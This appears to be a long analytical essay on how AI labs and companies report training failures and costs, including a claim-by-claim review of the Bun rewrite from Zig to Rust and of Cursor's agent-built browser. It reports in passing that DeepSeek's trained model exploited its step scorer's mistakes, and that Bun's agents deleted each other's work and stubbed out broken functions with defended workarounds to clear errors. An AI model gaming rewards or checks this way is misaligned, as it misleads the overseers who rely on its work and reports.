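Marin then accidentally included questions from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, in the training data for the last stage of the run. Leaked questions usually raise a model's score, but this model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model. The leaked copies were formatted differently from the test, and training on them had apparently made the model worse at handling the original format. A team that only looked for suspiciously good results would have missed the error. Marin also found that it had been shuffling its data badly, so it abandoned the stage and repeated it with clean data and a better shuffle. The GSM8K score rose from 54.7 to 69.1.

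Marin points out that the published total of 6.437 trillion tokens leaves out the short diagnostic runs and the abandoned final stage. That stage alone used another 1.074 trillion tokens, so the real total was at least 17% higher.

Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) summarizes the same events. It mentions the spikes and links to Marin's full retrospective, which readers would still need to learn how to rescue a model. It also says the project's success "speaks to the stability of the TPU platform", which may well be true, though Google makes TPUs.

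### The restart of SmolLM3

Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds tools for AI models, describes in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) how it trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 384 GPUs. After dealing with slow storage, a badly designed data-loading program and a problem with shuffling, the team relaunched the run. It looked fine for two days, but it had a fault that the loss curve did not reveal.

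About one trillion tokens into training SmolLM3, the team compared its test scores with those of SmolLM2, an older model with 1.7 billion parameters, at the same point. SmolLM3 was doing worse, even though it was bigger and had better data. The team had already tested almost every change between the two models. One of the few it hadn't tested was tensor parallelism, which splits the parameters of each layer across several GPUs, in this case two. So the team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the new recipe with and without tensor parallelism, and the version with it was consistently worse.

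The bug was in the random numbers that a model starts from. Both GPUs used the same seed, the number that determines a random sequence, so the two halves of each layer began with correlated values. Hugging Face fixed this with a couple of lines of code that added each GPU's position to its seed. After checking that models split across two GPUs now matched unsplit ones, it discarded the trillion tokens of training and started again.

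The team had learned from SmolLM2's intermediate checkpoints that something was wrong. It found and fixed the bug within a day because it had already tested the other parts of its training setup. Its small experiments before the launch had also used tensor parallelism, and their results had "made sense". Comparing these experiments with each other couldn't expose a bug that they all shared.

Running 384 GPUs for two days uses about 18,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $37,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. This was a cheap mistake for a large laboratory, which may make it easier to publish.

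### Olmo's lost days

The Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, is a nonprofit that publishes the weights, data, code and training logs of its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is unusually specific about how much time technical problems took up. One stage of training after the main run took several days instead of about 18 hours because the cluster was unstable. In the final round of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, stability problems took up at least one day out of about five. The paper's account of costs doesn't explain what caused the instability, and the only fix it mentions is resuming after crashes.

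*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2024), Ai2's paper on the previous generation of models, gives a better explanation of an earlier problem. Ai2's researchers found that many of the batches involved in loss spikes contained long runs of repeated text, so they filtered out documents with such runs. Filtering did not remove every spike, so they also changed the model's design. Ai2 has kept publishing its logs. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) links to a direct comparison between the new model's training and Olmo 3's.

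### What a smooth loss curve can hide

When engineers go back to an earlier checkpoint, the training steps they had run after it are no longer part of the model's history. A chart of the steps that led to the final model can therefore make the run look much more stable than it was.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) reports spikes both on the path to each finished model and on the branches discarded along the way. The K2 team, at a university in Abu Dhabi, trained six models. In the first phase of training the largest, which has 375 billion parameters, the team counted 83 episodes of spiking on the path it kept and 184 on the branches it discarded, so a chart of the kept path alone would show less than a third of the episodes.

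In one particularly persistent case, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The team's software resumed from step 199,500, and the loss spiked again at almost the same place. After ten such attempts, engineers went back to step 196,000 and got past the spike, but the problem reappeared about a thousand steps later. The software then resumed from the same checkpoint more than 40 times before someone intervened. The team says it deliberately set no limit because engineers can see from repeated failures at one step that the checkpoint needs attention, though fewer than 40 failures seem enough for that.

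The K2 team released its logs and 380 intermediate checkpoints, so others can check its counts. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) similarly states that DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, had no irrecoverable loss spikes and never had to roll back. This may be true, and it would be a considerable achievement, but others can't check it because DeepSeek did not publish the logs.

### DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts

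DeepSeek's paper on R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, has a short passage titled "Unsuccessful Attempts" about two methods the company tried and dropped. Leading laboratories rarely publish accounts of this kind.

The first was a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of an answer instead of just the result. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a given step was right. People could label steps correctly but not in the quantities needed, and automatic labeling was not good enough. The model being trained also learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes. DeepSeek concluded that the method could help pick the best of several answers, but that its benefits in training did not justify the extra computation.

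The second was Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. It had worked well in AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, so DeepSeek had to limit the search, and the model then tended to get stuck on mediocre answers. The search also depended on another model to judge unfinished answers, and DeepSeek had trouble training a good one.

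This was useful to other researchers, many of whom suspected that OpenAI's o1, the leading reasoning model at the time, relied on similar methods. DeepSeek added that its failures did not show the methods could never work. But the passage has no scores, model sizes or amounts of computing, so other laboratories can't tell how thoroughly DeepSeek tried tree search or how much its failure should discourage them.

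### What $5.576 million paid for

The best-known cost figure in AI comes from the DeepSeek-V3 report. DeepSeek used 2.664 million GPU-hours for the main training, 119,000 to let the model handle longer texts and 5,000 for the final training that follows. The total is 2.788 million. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000.

DeepSeek's report states that its $5.576 million figure covers only the official training run. The figure leaves out salaries and earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. It also assumes a hypothetical rent of $2 per GPU-hour, rather than using what DeepSeek paid for its chips. DeepSeek properly disclosed what the figure covers, but people are more likely to repeat the number than the caveat that follows it. Even Ettinger and colleagues, who criticize the habit of quoting a single dollar figure, cite the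 $5.576 million without mentioning what it excludes.

Olmo's developers propose reporting elapsed time instead. Training and evaluating the first 32-billion-parameter Think model, Olmo's reasoning version, took 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $2.75 million, including crashes, evaluations and repeated attempts to find good settings. The first and longest stage of training, about 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and 35 days on 1,024, would cost $1.95 million at the same rate. Counting the full 56 days instead of just this stage therefore raises the reported cost by 41%. The larger figure still excludes the cost of developing the training recipe on smaller models.

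The blog post *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, citing Hugging Face's playbook, puts experiments and debugging for SmolLM3 at over 160,000 GPU-hours. The final run took a month on 384 GPUs, or about 276,000 GPU-hours, so Hugging Face used nearly six GPU-hours on experiments and debugging for every ten on the final run. At that ratio, DeepSeek-V3 would have cost about $8.8 million, including experiments and debugging. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows its real ratio, and a laboratory that invents new methods probably needs more experiments than one that mostly combines known ones.

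In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), the research group Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024 at about $5 billion, apart from about $2 billion for running models for customers. Only a minority of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The rest paid for experiments, other research and models that never came out. Epoch took the spending totals from press reports and estimated the cost of the final runs itself, so the exact split is uncertain. If it is even roughly right, the cost of the final runs alone leaves out more than half of what OpenAI spent on developing models, even without counting salaries.

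The $5.576 million figure is the cost of repeating DeepSeek's training run for someone who already has its method. DeepSeek hasn't published what it would cost to build a company capable of developing that method.

### Models that were delayed, downgraded or dropped

When a company cancels a model, it may not publish a paper. Most of what the public knows then comes from journalists' unnamed sources, who may be well informed but may also have a grievance or know only part of the story.

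Meta said on the record in April 2025 that Behemoth had served as a teacher for the smaller Llama 4 models, which learned partly from its outputs, so the project was not a total loss. The claims that Behemoth performed poorly and that Meta stopped testing it come from unnamed sources cited by the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times. The two newspapers' reports came two months apart and are consistent with each other, and Meta's reply did not dispute them, so weak performance was very probably a large part of why Meta stopped. Meta also reorganized its AI work under new leaders that summer, and they may have preferred to start afresh. The research firm SemiAnalysis suggested several technical causes for the weak performance, including a change partway through training in how Behemoth assigned tokens to its specialized parts, but Meta has not confirmed any of them.

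**Orion.** In February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would release GPT-4.5, the model it had called Orion internally. It came out that month, and in April OpenAI told developers that it would remove the model from its API in July because the newer GPT-4.1 was similar or better at many tasks and much cheaper. These facts are certain, but the accounts of disappointing results come from the press. The Information reported in November 2024 that Orion improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. In December, the Wall Street Journal described Orion as the project meant to become GPT-5 and reported that OpenAI had done at least two long training runs, both of which fell short of its researchers' hopes. The Journal gave an estimate of about half a billion dollars in computing costs for a six-month run.

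OpenAI later gave a more favorable account. In a video from April 2025, members of the team recalled that they had set out to make a model ten times smarter than GPT-4, and said they had done so, as measured by effective compute. They also said that the training run kept failing in ways that seemed unrelated, and that the engineers voted on the likely cause. Nearly all the failures turned out to come from the cause with the fewest votes, a rarely triggered fault in the function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, a standard software library. This is more than most companies reveal about a flagship model, but it comes from a conversation rather than a record that anyone can check. Outsiders can't tell whether Orion met its target, because OpenAI did not publish the target beforehand. Readers can be confident that GPT-4.5 was expensive to run and was available in the API only briefly, and fairly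 confident that some people at OpenAI had hoped for more.

DeepSeek's R2 is a much weaker case. Reuters reported in February 2025, from unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had planned to release a successor to R1 by early May and wanted to release it sooner. In June, The Information reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was not satisfied with the model's performance. In August, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train it on Huawei's chips, but had run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's for training. These explanations are compatible, but DeepSeek had announced neither the model nor a release date, so even the claim that R2 was delayed depends on the sources. DeepSeek released an improved R1 in May and, in August, V3.1, which combined reasoning and quick answers in one model, so it may have stopped needing a separate R2. The Huawei account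 is plausible and detailed, but not established.

**GPT-6.1 Astra**, which OpenAI withdrew before its October launch, is the clearest case from 2026. It probably did badly in internal safety testing, since the reports cited earlier agree on this. Unlike in the other three cases, the reported problem was the model's behavior rather than its capability.

### Who publishes, and about what

In these cases, both nonprofits and businesses were open about their problems. Ai2, Marin and the K2 team are nonprofit efforts. Hugging Face is a company, and it published the clearest account of a restart. Meta was already one of the largest businesses in the world when it published the OPT logbook.

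Releasing weights is no better a predictor of whether a company reports its failures. Anyone can download Llama 4 Scout, but Meta has not explained what happened to Behemoth. DeepSeek releases weights and wrote about two failed methods, but it said nothing about R2. Some companies also publish failures without releasing the model involved. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) relays figures from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, showing 38,236 failures that produced an explicit signal and 5,948 that did not over three months on a cluster of 9,600 GPUs. Faulty chips are easier for a company to admit to than a failed model, especially when another company made the chips.

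Outsiders can test a finished model if its weights are released, but they need logs, discarded branches and intermediate checkpoints to find out how many attempts it took. Most releases of weights leave these out.

The purpose of a project better explains how openly its developers describe what went wrong. Marin exists to show others how to train models, and a record of its mistakes helps do that. Hugging Face gains when more people train models with its tools. Meta built OPT to reproduce the abilities of a model that OpenAI had announced two years earlier, so it had little to lose by describing the difficulties. It had more to lose with Behemoth, which was supposed to beat the best models in the world.

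The runs documented by even the most open developers ended in a model they were willing to release. Marin documented its failed optimizer and contaminated final stage in full, but these were problems in training a model that eventually worked. No large laboratory appears to have published a similar record for a model it gave up on.

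## The Bun rewrite: one company account examined claim by claim

Bun is a toolkit for JavaScript and TypeScript, the main languages of web programming. Since its first release in July 2022, it has run programs, installed the packages they depend on, bundled their files and run their tests. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Claude Code runs on it. Because Bun is open source, outsiders can compare its developer's account with the code and its history.

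In May 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used an unreleased Anthropic model to translate Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explained how he did it, what it cost and what went wrong, and disclosed at the top that he works for Anthropic. The company had an obvious interest in the story, since the model, Claude Fable 5, went on sale in June. The project also served as a demonstration of what agents can do, as did Cursor's web browser and GitHub's rewrite of its Copilot agent.

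### From experiment to release

On May 4, Sumner added a code translation guide to Bun's public repository, which angered many programmers. He replied on the forum Hacker News on May 5 that nobody had committed to a rewrite and that "There's a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely", according to *Opinion on Bun's RIIR* (2026), a critical blog post. On May 14, he reversed course and merged the Rust version into Bun's main code, as *Anthropic’s Bun Rust rewrite merged at speed of AI* (Anderson, 2026) reported the same day.

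Sumner later said that he had not expected the experiment to work and changed his mind a few days in, when much of the test suite began to pass. This fits the public history. The Rust code did not compile on May 5, so his doubt was reasonable.

According to the company, Claude Code began using the Rust version on June 17. An outsider could easily check this claim. On July 19, Willison (2026) searched the Claude Code program on his own computer and found the names of 563 Rust files and the version number Bun 1.4.0, which did not yet have a stable release.

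Sumner published his account on July 8, almost eight weeks after the merge. In *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely reported meeting him shortly before. Sumner did not want to say much then because US export controls had temporarily taken Fable out of service.

The stable release, Bun 1.4, came out on August 20, later than the team had announced. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* collects the team's announced dates from social media. On June 24, Sumner said the release would come out on July 7. His account, published on July 8, gives no new date. In August he postponed the release several more times, usually by a day or two.

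The 11 days in Sumner's account cover the time from starting the rewrite to merging it. The stable release came 98 days later. The team also added many features during those 98 days, and nobody has published how much of that time the team spent repairing the translation.

### How the agents translated the code

In Zig, programmers have to free memory manually when the program no longer needs it. If they free it too early, the program may use memory that now holds something else. If they free it twice, the program may crash, and if they forget to free it, the memory leaks. Bun is especially prone to these mistakes because it has to combine manual memory management with JavaScript's automatic system. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes and adds most of the cleanup code itself.

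Sumner started by talking with Claude for about three hours about how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude turned the conversation into a porting guide, which Gergely says was 600 lines long. A second document recorded how long each piece of data in Bun's structures had to stay in memory. Agents drafted it, other agents criticized it and Sumner read it over.

He then tried the method on three of the 1,448 Zig files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two compared it with the original and the guide, and a fourth made corrections. Sumner calls the comparison adversarial review. The reviewers were also Claude, but they started without the first agent's reasoning and were told to look for reasons the code was wrong. In one case, the new code passed an object to a library that would close it a moment later, but freed the object's memory immediately. The library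 would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled, but a reviewer caught the mistake.

The agents shared one copy of the repository, and within two minutes of the full run starting, they began hiding, restoring and deleting each other's unsaved work. Sumner banned the commands responsible and split the job across four copies with 16 agents in each. At their fastest, the 64 agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, but Sumner wrote that "absolutely none of it worked yet."

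The agents then had about 16,000 compiler errors to fix, which took roughly 12 hours by Gergely's count. Some agents removed errors by replacing the broken functions with empty stand-ins, and wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. He reports that the problem stopped a few hours later.

Then the agents worked through Bun's test suite, which is written in TypeScript and so could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. Some tests are deliberately demanding, and the machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times. When Bun's automatic testing servers first ran the whole suite, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 failed. Sumner merged the code once every test passed on all six platforms. On Debian Linux alone, the suite had 60,624 tests, which made almost 1.4 million separate checks.

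Readers can compare much of this with the public record. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outsider's analysis of the repository, counted 6,755 commits (saved changes) against Sumner's 6,778, and 1,009,257 new lines against his 1,009,272. It inferred from the commits' time zones that 6,667 came from an automated system and 88 from Sumner's own computer. *AI and Rust triggers*, a forum thread, includes a count of 732,281 lines of Rust in the merged repository and 574,563 lines of Zig. The Zig count is about 7% higher than Sumner's, probably because the two counts include different files.

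Sumner also reported "0 tests skipped or deleted" and checked by hand that the tests were running, but tests could still have been edited. The history contains three branches for stabilizing flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. Stabilizing them can be legitimate, but a reader would have to look at those changes to know how demanding the final tests were.

AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026), a developer's defense of the rewrite, praises Sumner for describing a procedure instead of pretending a single prompt was enough. The praise is fair, because another team could avoid several expensive mistakes by reading about Sumner's.

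### Nineteen regressions

Sumner lists 19 known regressions from the rewrite, all fixed by July 8. He describes four of them and gives the number of each fix, so readers can look it up.

He writes that most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a single line updated a list and checked the result. Zig ran that line in every version of the program, but the Rust equivalent is left out of the release version. The list therefore wasn't updated in that version, and a feature that refreshes web pages during development sometimes broke. Developers testing the debug version saw nothing wrong.

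Another came from a placeholder that nobody replaced. An agent had set the size of a block of memory to 64, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real value, which was 2,048 in the Zig code. The error cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and large projects ran into the limit. It got past two reviewers and the full test suite despite the comment.

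The account omits an early complaint. On May 15, the day after the merge, someone reported in Bun's issue tracker that the code failed checks by Miri, according to *Opinion on Bun's RIIR*. Miri is a tool that detects undefined behavior, meaning operations whose results Rust does not guarantee. Bun's coding bot wrote a fix and Claude reviewed it. Sumner mentions only that Miri now runs on a growing share of the code. He is more open about a related weakness, that about 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't give its usual guarantees. He expects that share to fall.

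### What $165,000 paid for

Sumner gives the number of tokens the project used before the merge and puts their cost at "around $165,000 at API pricing". Cached input costs less because the model has already processed it.

| Tokens | Millions | List price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | 5,900 | $10 | $59,000 |
| Output | 690 | $50 | $34,500 |
| Cached input | 72,000 | $1 | $72,000 |
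| Total | | | $165,500 |

All three prices match those listed for Fable 5 in Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a rate card from August, and Anthropic had announced the same input and output prices at the June launch. The total may leave out the charge for storing text in the cache, which is at least $12.50 per million tokens. Sumner does not report how many tokens the agents stored. If they had stored all of the uncached input at that rate, the total would be $180,250.

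Fable 5 was not on sale in May, so it had no public price. The closest model Anthropic sold then was Claude Mythos Preview, which was available to a restricted group at more than twice the price. Prices have since fallen, and the same tokens would cost $89,200 at the rates listed on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page ($8, $40 and $0.20). Sumner's token counts are therefore more useful than his dollar figure, because readers can use them to recalculate the cost when prices change.

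Anthropic did not pay $165,500 either. Willison (2026) pointed out that its employees get their tokens free, and Gergely noted that Anthropic sells tokens at a margin, so running the model cost it less than the list price.

The figure leaves out several costs, starting with staff time. Sumner, who knew the code better than anyone, spent most of the 11 days watching the agents and correcting their instructions. His pay for those days would be small beside the token bill, but other employees also worked on the code after the merge.

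The account also gives no figure for the cost of automated testing or of the rented machine the agents worked on. Sumner's chart of the test results covers 135 builds before the merge. A complete build split the suite into as many as 142 parallel jobs, so the project may have used up to 19,000 jobs.

The largest omission is probably the work after the merge. By July 8 this included 11 rounds of security review by Claude and round-the-clock automatic testing of Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files. In the month before Piirainen wrote, shortly before the stable release, Bun's coding bot made about 15,800 commits, more than twice as many as the entire rewrite took before the merge. Not all of these can be attributed to the rewrite, because RedMonk, an analyst firm, found that bots were already writing over half of Bun's commits at times in August 2025, long before the rewrite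 began.

Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, was among the first to point out these gaps, and noted that Bun's team had never claimed the $165,000 covered everything. Lockwood also suggested a total approaching $800,000, but this is a hypothetical figure, introduced with "If we imagine" and based on an assumed $10,000 a day since the merge. No bill or token count supports it. The figure shows how quickly the cost could grow, but it should not be quoted as an estimate of what Anthropic spent.

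Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the rewrite by hand. He adds that Bun would never have spent that year, because it would have meant going without new features and fixes. By his account, then, the agents made possible a project the team would otherwise have skipped, so their value is not three salaries saved and is harder to put a price on.

### Kelley's technical objections

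Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, answered the day after Sumner's post with *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026). He is no more neutral than Sumner, because Bun was one of the best-known programs written in Zig and gave Zig's foundation $60,000 a year until some time after the sale to Anthropic. But readers can judge several of his points without trusting him or Sumner. Bun's team does not appear to have replied to him directly, so the replies below come from Sumner's original account, later releases and the public record.

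Kelley asks why a test suite that let so many bugs through in Zig should be good enough to approve a million lines that no human had reviewed. He is right that it wasn't enough, since it missed all 19 regressions and the 128 bugs that Sumner says were in the last Zig version and are fixed in the Rust one. Sumner says he also had two AI reviewers read every line, used the compiler to check memory use, and read "a lot of the code" himself, side by side with the original. A translation also has an easier standard to meet than new software, because it only has to behave as the old version did, including its bugs.

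The best answer would have been to run both versions on many real projects and compare the results. Bun's team later did something like this when it translated Microsoft's TypeScript checker. The new version passed all 51,210 official test comparisons, but Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, wrote that for such a complex project "conformance tests aren't enough". The team also deliberately misconfigured 72 open-source projects and checked that the old and new programs reported identical errors. The July account of the Bun rewrite describes no comparison on that scale.

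**Smaller files.** In a section headed "Bun is better in Rust", Sumner reported that Bun's program file had shrunk by about 20% on Linux and Windows. Kelley objected that much of the reduction came from engineering unrelated to Rust, and Sumner's own numbers support him. The file shrank by 18 MB on each system (from 88 MB to 70 MB on Linux), but the rewrite accounted for only 6.8 MB of that on Linux and 3.8 MB on Windows. The rest came from merging identical pieces of code and from trimming and compressing language data. Even the part due to the rewrite came largely from removing an overused Zig feature, and Kelley says Zig's developers had warned Bun about it for years.

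The reduction was also smaller in the finished release. The release post, *Bun 1.4* (2026), which Sumner wrote with four colleagues, gives these sizes for common processors:

| Platform | Last Zig version | July preview | Stable release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux x64 | 88.5 MB | 70 MB | 77.0 MB |
| Windows x64 | 93.9 MB | 76 MB | 84.8 MB |
| macOS arm64 | 60.2 MB | Not given | 61.2 MB |

That makes the file 13% smaller on Linux and 10% smaller on Windows, but larger on a Mac. New features may explain the growth since July. The release post states the Mac figure plainly, but readers who saw only the July account will remember the 20% figure.

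Kelley suspected the account came out so late because the team was shrinking the file first. Gergely reported that Sumner was waiting for Fable to return, which is a simpler explanation, though both could be true.

**Speed.** Sumner measured the Rust version as 2–5% faster and credited link-time optimization, which lets a compiler improve code across the boundaries between separately built parts. Kelley replied that Zig had supported this throughout Bun's existence. He said Zig stopped turning it on by default because of bugs in a shared compiler component, which also affect Rust. If the Zig version was built without it, Sumner's benchmark compares build settings as well as languages. Anyone could settle this by rebuilding the Zig version with link-time optimization on and repeating the test.

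**Compile times.** Kelley also noticed that Sumner gave no compile times, which matter to people who work on the code every day. Kelley's own project, the Zig compiler, is about as large as Bun was, and it takes 16 seconds to build from scratch and 90 milliseconds to rebuild after an edit. Those figures don't show that Bun became slower to build. But Sumner wrote that he had split the Rust code into about 100 parts to make it compile faster, so he must have had some idea of the result. Leaving out the compile times is a real omission, though any programmer with a copy of the code can measure them.

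The two accounts conflict on fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of random or damaged input to see whether it crashes. Sumner lists continuous fuzzing of Bun's functions among the precautions the team was "already doing" before the rewrite. Kelley writes that Bun's team had told Zig's developers in calls that it wasn't fuzzing anything. Both could be accurate if the calls took place before the fuzzing started, but neither gives a date. Outsiders can't check private calls, and Sumner did not publish any fuzzing records. The parser fuzzing that the team added after the merge is better documented. It had run 100 billion times and led to around 15 proposed fixes, though the team could have fuzzed the parsers in Zig too.

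These points reflect a larger disagreement about how to prevent bugs. Sumner presents the choice as one between a language that prevents memory bugs and a style guide that programmers have to remember. Kelley says that the main way to get rid of bugs is to spend time on them. Bun 1.4 offers some evidence for each view. Several leaks in error-handling code disappeared because Rust cleans up automatically. The team also fixed a leak of about 3 MB each time Bun bundled a project, which it had tried to fix in Zig but did not trust the result enough to merge. As a result, 2,000 builds now take 609 MB of memory instead of 6,745 MB. But according to the release post, other large gains came from ordinary engineering, mainly a better memory allocator and less frequent garbage collection. Claude Code's processor use fell by half, and the explanation given does not depend on Rust.

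### Prisma's production test

The most useful outside evidence comes from Prisma, a database company that launched a hosting service, Prisma Compute, on a preview of the Rust version. Its engineers had found two serious faults in the Zig version and retested both.

The first was a memory leak. A short script repeatedly read the same file on a machine with 1 GiB of memory and forced Bun to clean up after each read. On the last Zig release, memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 reads, and in a longer run the system killed the program. On the Rust preview, the script completed 4,096 reads and memory use peaked at about 118 MiB. The script and both version numbers are public, so others can repeat the test.

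The second fault was worse for Prisma. Its service pauses a customer's program when nobody is using it. After a pause, the Zig version kept counting dead database connections as live, so new queries waited forever for a free connection. The connections recovered on the Rust version. Prisma does not report how many times it tried this.

Prisma claims only that the particular failure it kept hitting went away, and it adds that the unsafe code needs auditing and the translated code still needs human review. The preview contained other changes besides the translation, so the tests can't show that Rust fixed either fault. Prisma also chose the tests because the old version failed them, so they can reveal an improvement but will not find anything that used to work and is now broken.

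Prisma's evaluation isn't quite independent. Prisma did not write the Rust version, but it had contributed fixes to Bun, sells a service that depends on Bun, and appears as a satisfied customer in Sumner's account. Still, it had more reason to be honest than most customers who give testimonials, because its own customers' programs would have failed if it had been wrong. The service has been generally available since August, and Prisma has not gone back to the Zig version, but it has published no count of crashes or other incidents since the launch.

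Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for other companies, has also adopted the new version. *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (Allam, 2026) describes running a small task 20 times on each of Trigger.dev's runtimes to compare memory use at startup. But for most of Bun's improvements, Allam quotes Bun's own figures, so the post adds no new evidence for them.

### Faults reported since August

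Bun 1.4.3, released on October 10, fixed 166 issues. This number is hard to interpret because Bun fixes many bugs in every release, and the release notes do not separate bugs introduced by the translation from older bugs and faults in new features. The more than 5,000 proposed changes that Piirainen found waiting for approval in August are also hard to interpret, because some would fix bugs and others would add features. A bot wrote many of them, and it can produce proposals faster than people can read them.

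Bun also published security advisories in October. Allam mentions two fixes, an updated decoder for a compression format and the removal of a compromised certificate from the list Bun trusts, and neither appears to correct a translation error.

*【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a November 14 post on the Japanese programming blog エンジニアノート, described moving two small tools from the last Zig version to Bun 1.4.4. Four things broke: an old function for sending web headers was gone, a file-reading function returned one piece of data at a time instead of everything available, a feature for exchanging text with C code worked differently, and Bun rejected a loosely written settings file that it used to accept. All four were easy to fix and look more like deliberate changes than mistakes in translation. Bun publishes a list of such changes for people who are upgrading, but they are still regressions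 for a user whose server stops working.

The translation was probably basically sound, since none of these reports describes a disaster and Claude Code's users would have noticed a badly broken Bun. But the final number of regressions may be higher than 19, which was the number Sumner knew of in July, six weeks before most users got the Rust version. The team doesn't appear to have updated that count.

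### The account on the six questions

| Question | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aim, fixed in advance | Partial | On May 5 Sumner named performance, passing the test suite and maintainability as things he wanted to learn about. He set no target for crashes or leaks, the reason he later gave for the rewrite. |
| What the team tried | Good | He describes the false starts and how he corrected them, but leaves out the Miri complaint. |
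| Cost | Good for tokens, poor for the project | The token counts are exact and marked as "pre-merge". Staff, testing and later work have no figures. |
| Outcome against aim | Partial | He measures leaks, speed and size, but gives no crash rate and mixes gains from Rust with gains from other work. |
| Causes of failures | Good | He traces four regressions to particular lines of code. The other 15 get one general explanation. |
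| What outsiders can check | Very good | The code, the commits and the tests are public. The fuzzing records and data from Claude Code's users are not. |

Few of the accounts in earlier sections would score as well as this one, and its low marks would be easy to raise. Sumner wrote that he was tired of going to sleep worrying about crashes. Anthropic evidently collects data on how Bun performs inside Claude Code, since Sumner used it to show that startup time on Linux fell from 517 to 464 milliseconds. If that data includes crashes, Anthropic could publish how often Claude Code crashed in the weeks before and after June 17.

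## Other programs written by agents and what outsiders found

Outsiders could check much of Sumner's account of the Bun rewrite because Bun's code and history are public. Several other companies have reported that agents wrote large programs for them. Some released the code with their accounts and others did not, which greatly affected how soon anyone found the weak points.

### Cursor's browser

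Cursor makes a code editor built around AI agents. In January 2026 its chief executive, Michael Truell, announced on X that agents had built a web browser in a week of uninterrupted work. He wrote that it "kind of works", and the post drew over 6 million views, according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). In a passage that the user nindalf copied to the forum Hacker News, Truell wrote that the browser had more than 3 million lines of code, a rendering engine written "from-scratch", and its own software for running JavaScript.

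Wilson Lin, the engineer who ran the project, was more careful. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, gave the size as over 1 million lines in 1,000 files. He called building a browser from scratch the goal, and never wrote that the result worked. (The two counts may cover different files, but neither man explained the gap.)

Most of Lin's article is about getting hundreds of agents to cooperate, and it describes the failed attempts well. At first the agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file, which each agent locked while using it. They held the locks too long or failed to release them, and 20 agents did about as much work as two or three would have. When Cursor tried a system without locks, the agents avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes. Cursor then divided them into planners, which create tasks, and workers, which each complete one task and ignore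 everything else. It also tried an agent that checked and combined the workers' changes, but dropped it because it delayed the other agents.

Lin linked to the code but did not explain how to build it or name a version that worked. Two days after he published, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the code failed to compile, with 34 errors. None of the latest 100 commits compiled cleanly either. embedding-shapes thought a browser should at least compile and display a simple page, and noted that Cursor had never explicitly claimed this one could.

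Lin, posting on Hacker News as wilsonzlin, replied that the harness sometimes left the code incomplete and that he had merged a newer version that fixed the build. Another user asked whether an agent or a person had made the repairs, which matters because Cursor was advertising the absence of human help. Readers found one commit by Cursor's agent and others under several user names, but Lin does not seem to have answered the question in that thread.

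The repaired browser ran when Willison (2026) followed the new instructions on a Mac, as he describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a post that borrows Lin's title. Google's home page was mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. Willison's own site was legible, but a closing quotation mark was repeated where it should have appeared once. He was impressed, and took the obvious glitches as evidence that the agents had not just wrapped an existing browser engine.

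### Why none of the 100 commits compiled

Lin told Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that if every commit had to compile, thousands of agents would spend their time waiting for one another. So Cursor let them introduce small errors, which he said other agents fixed "after a few commits". The number of errors stayed steady.

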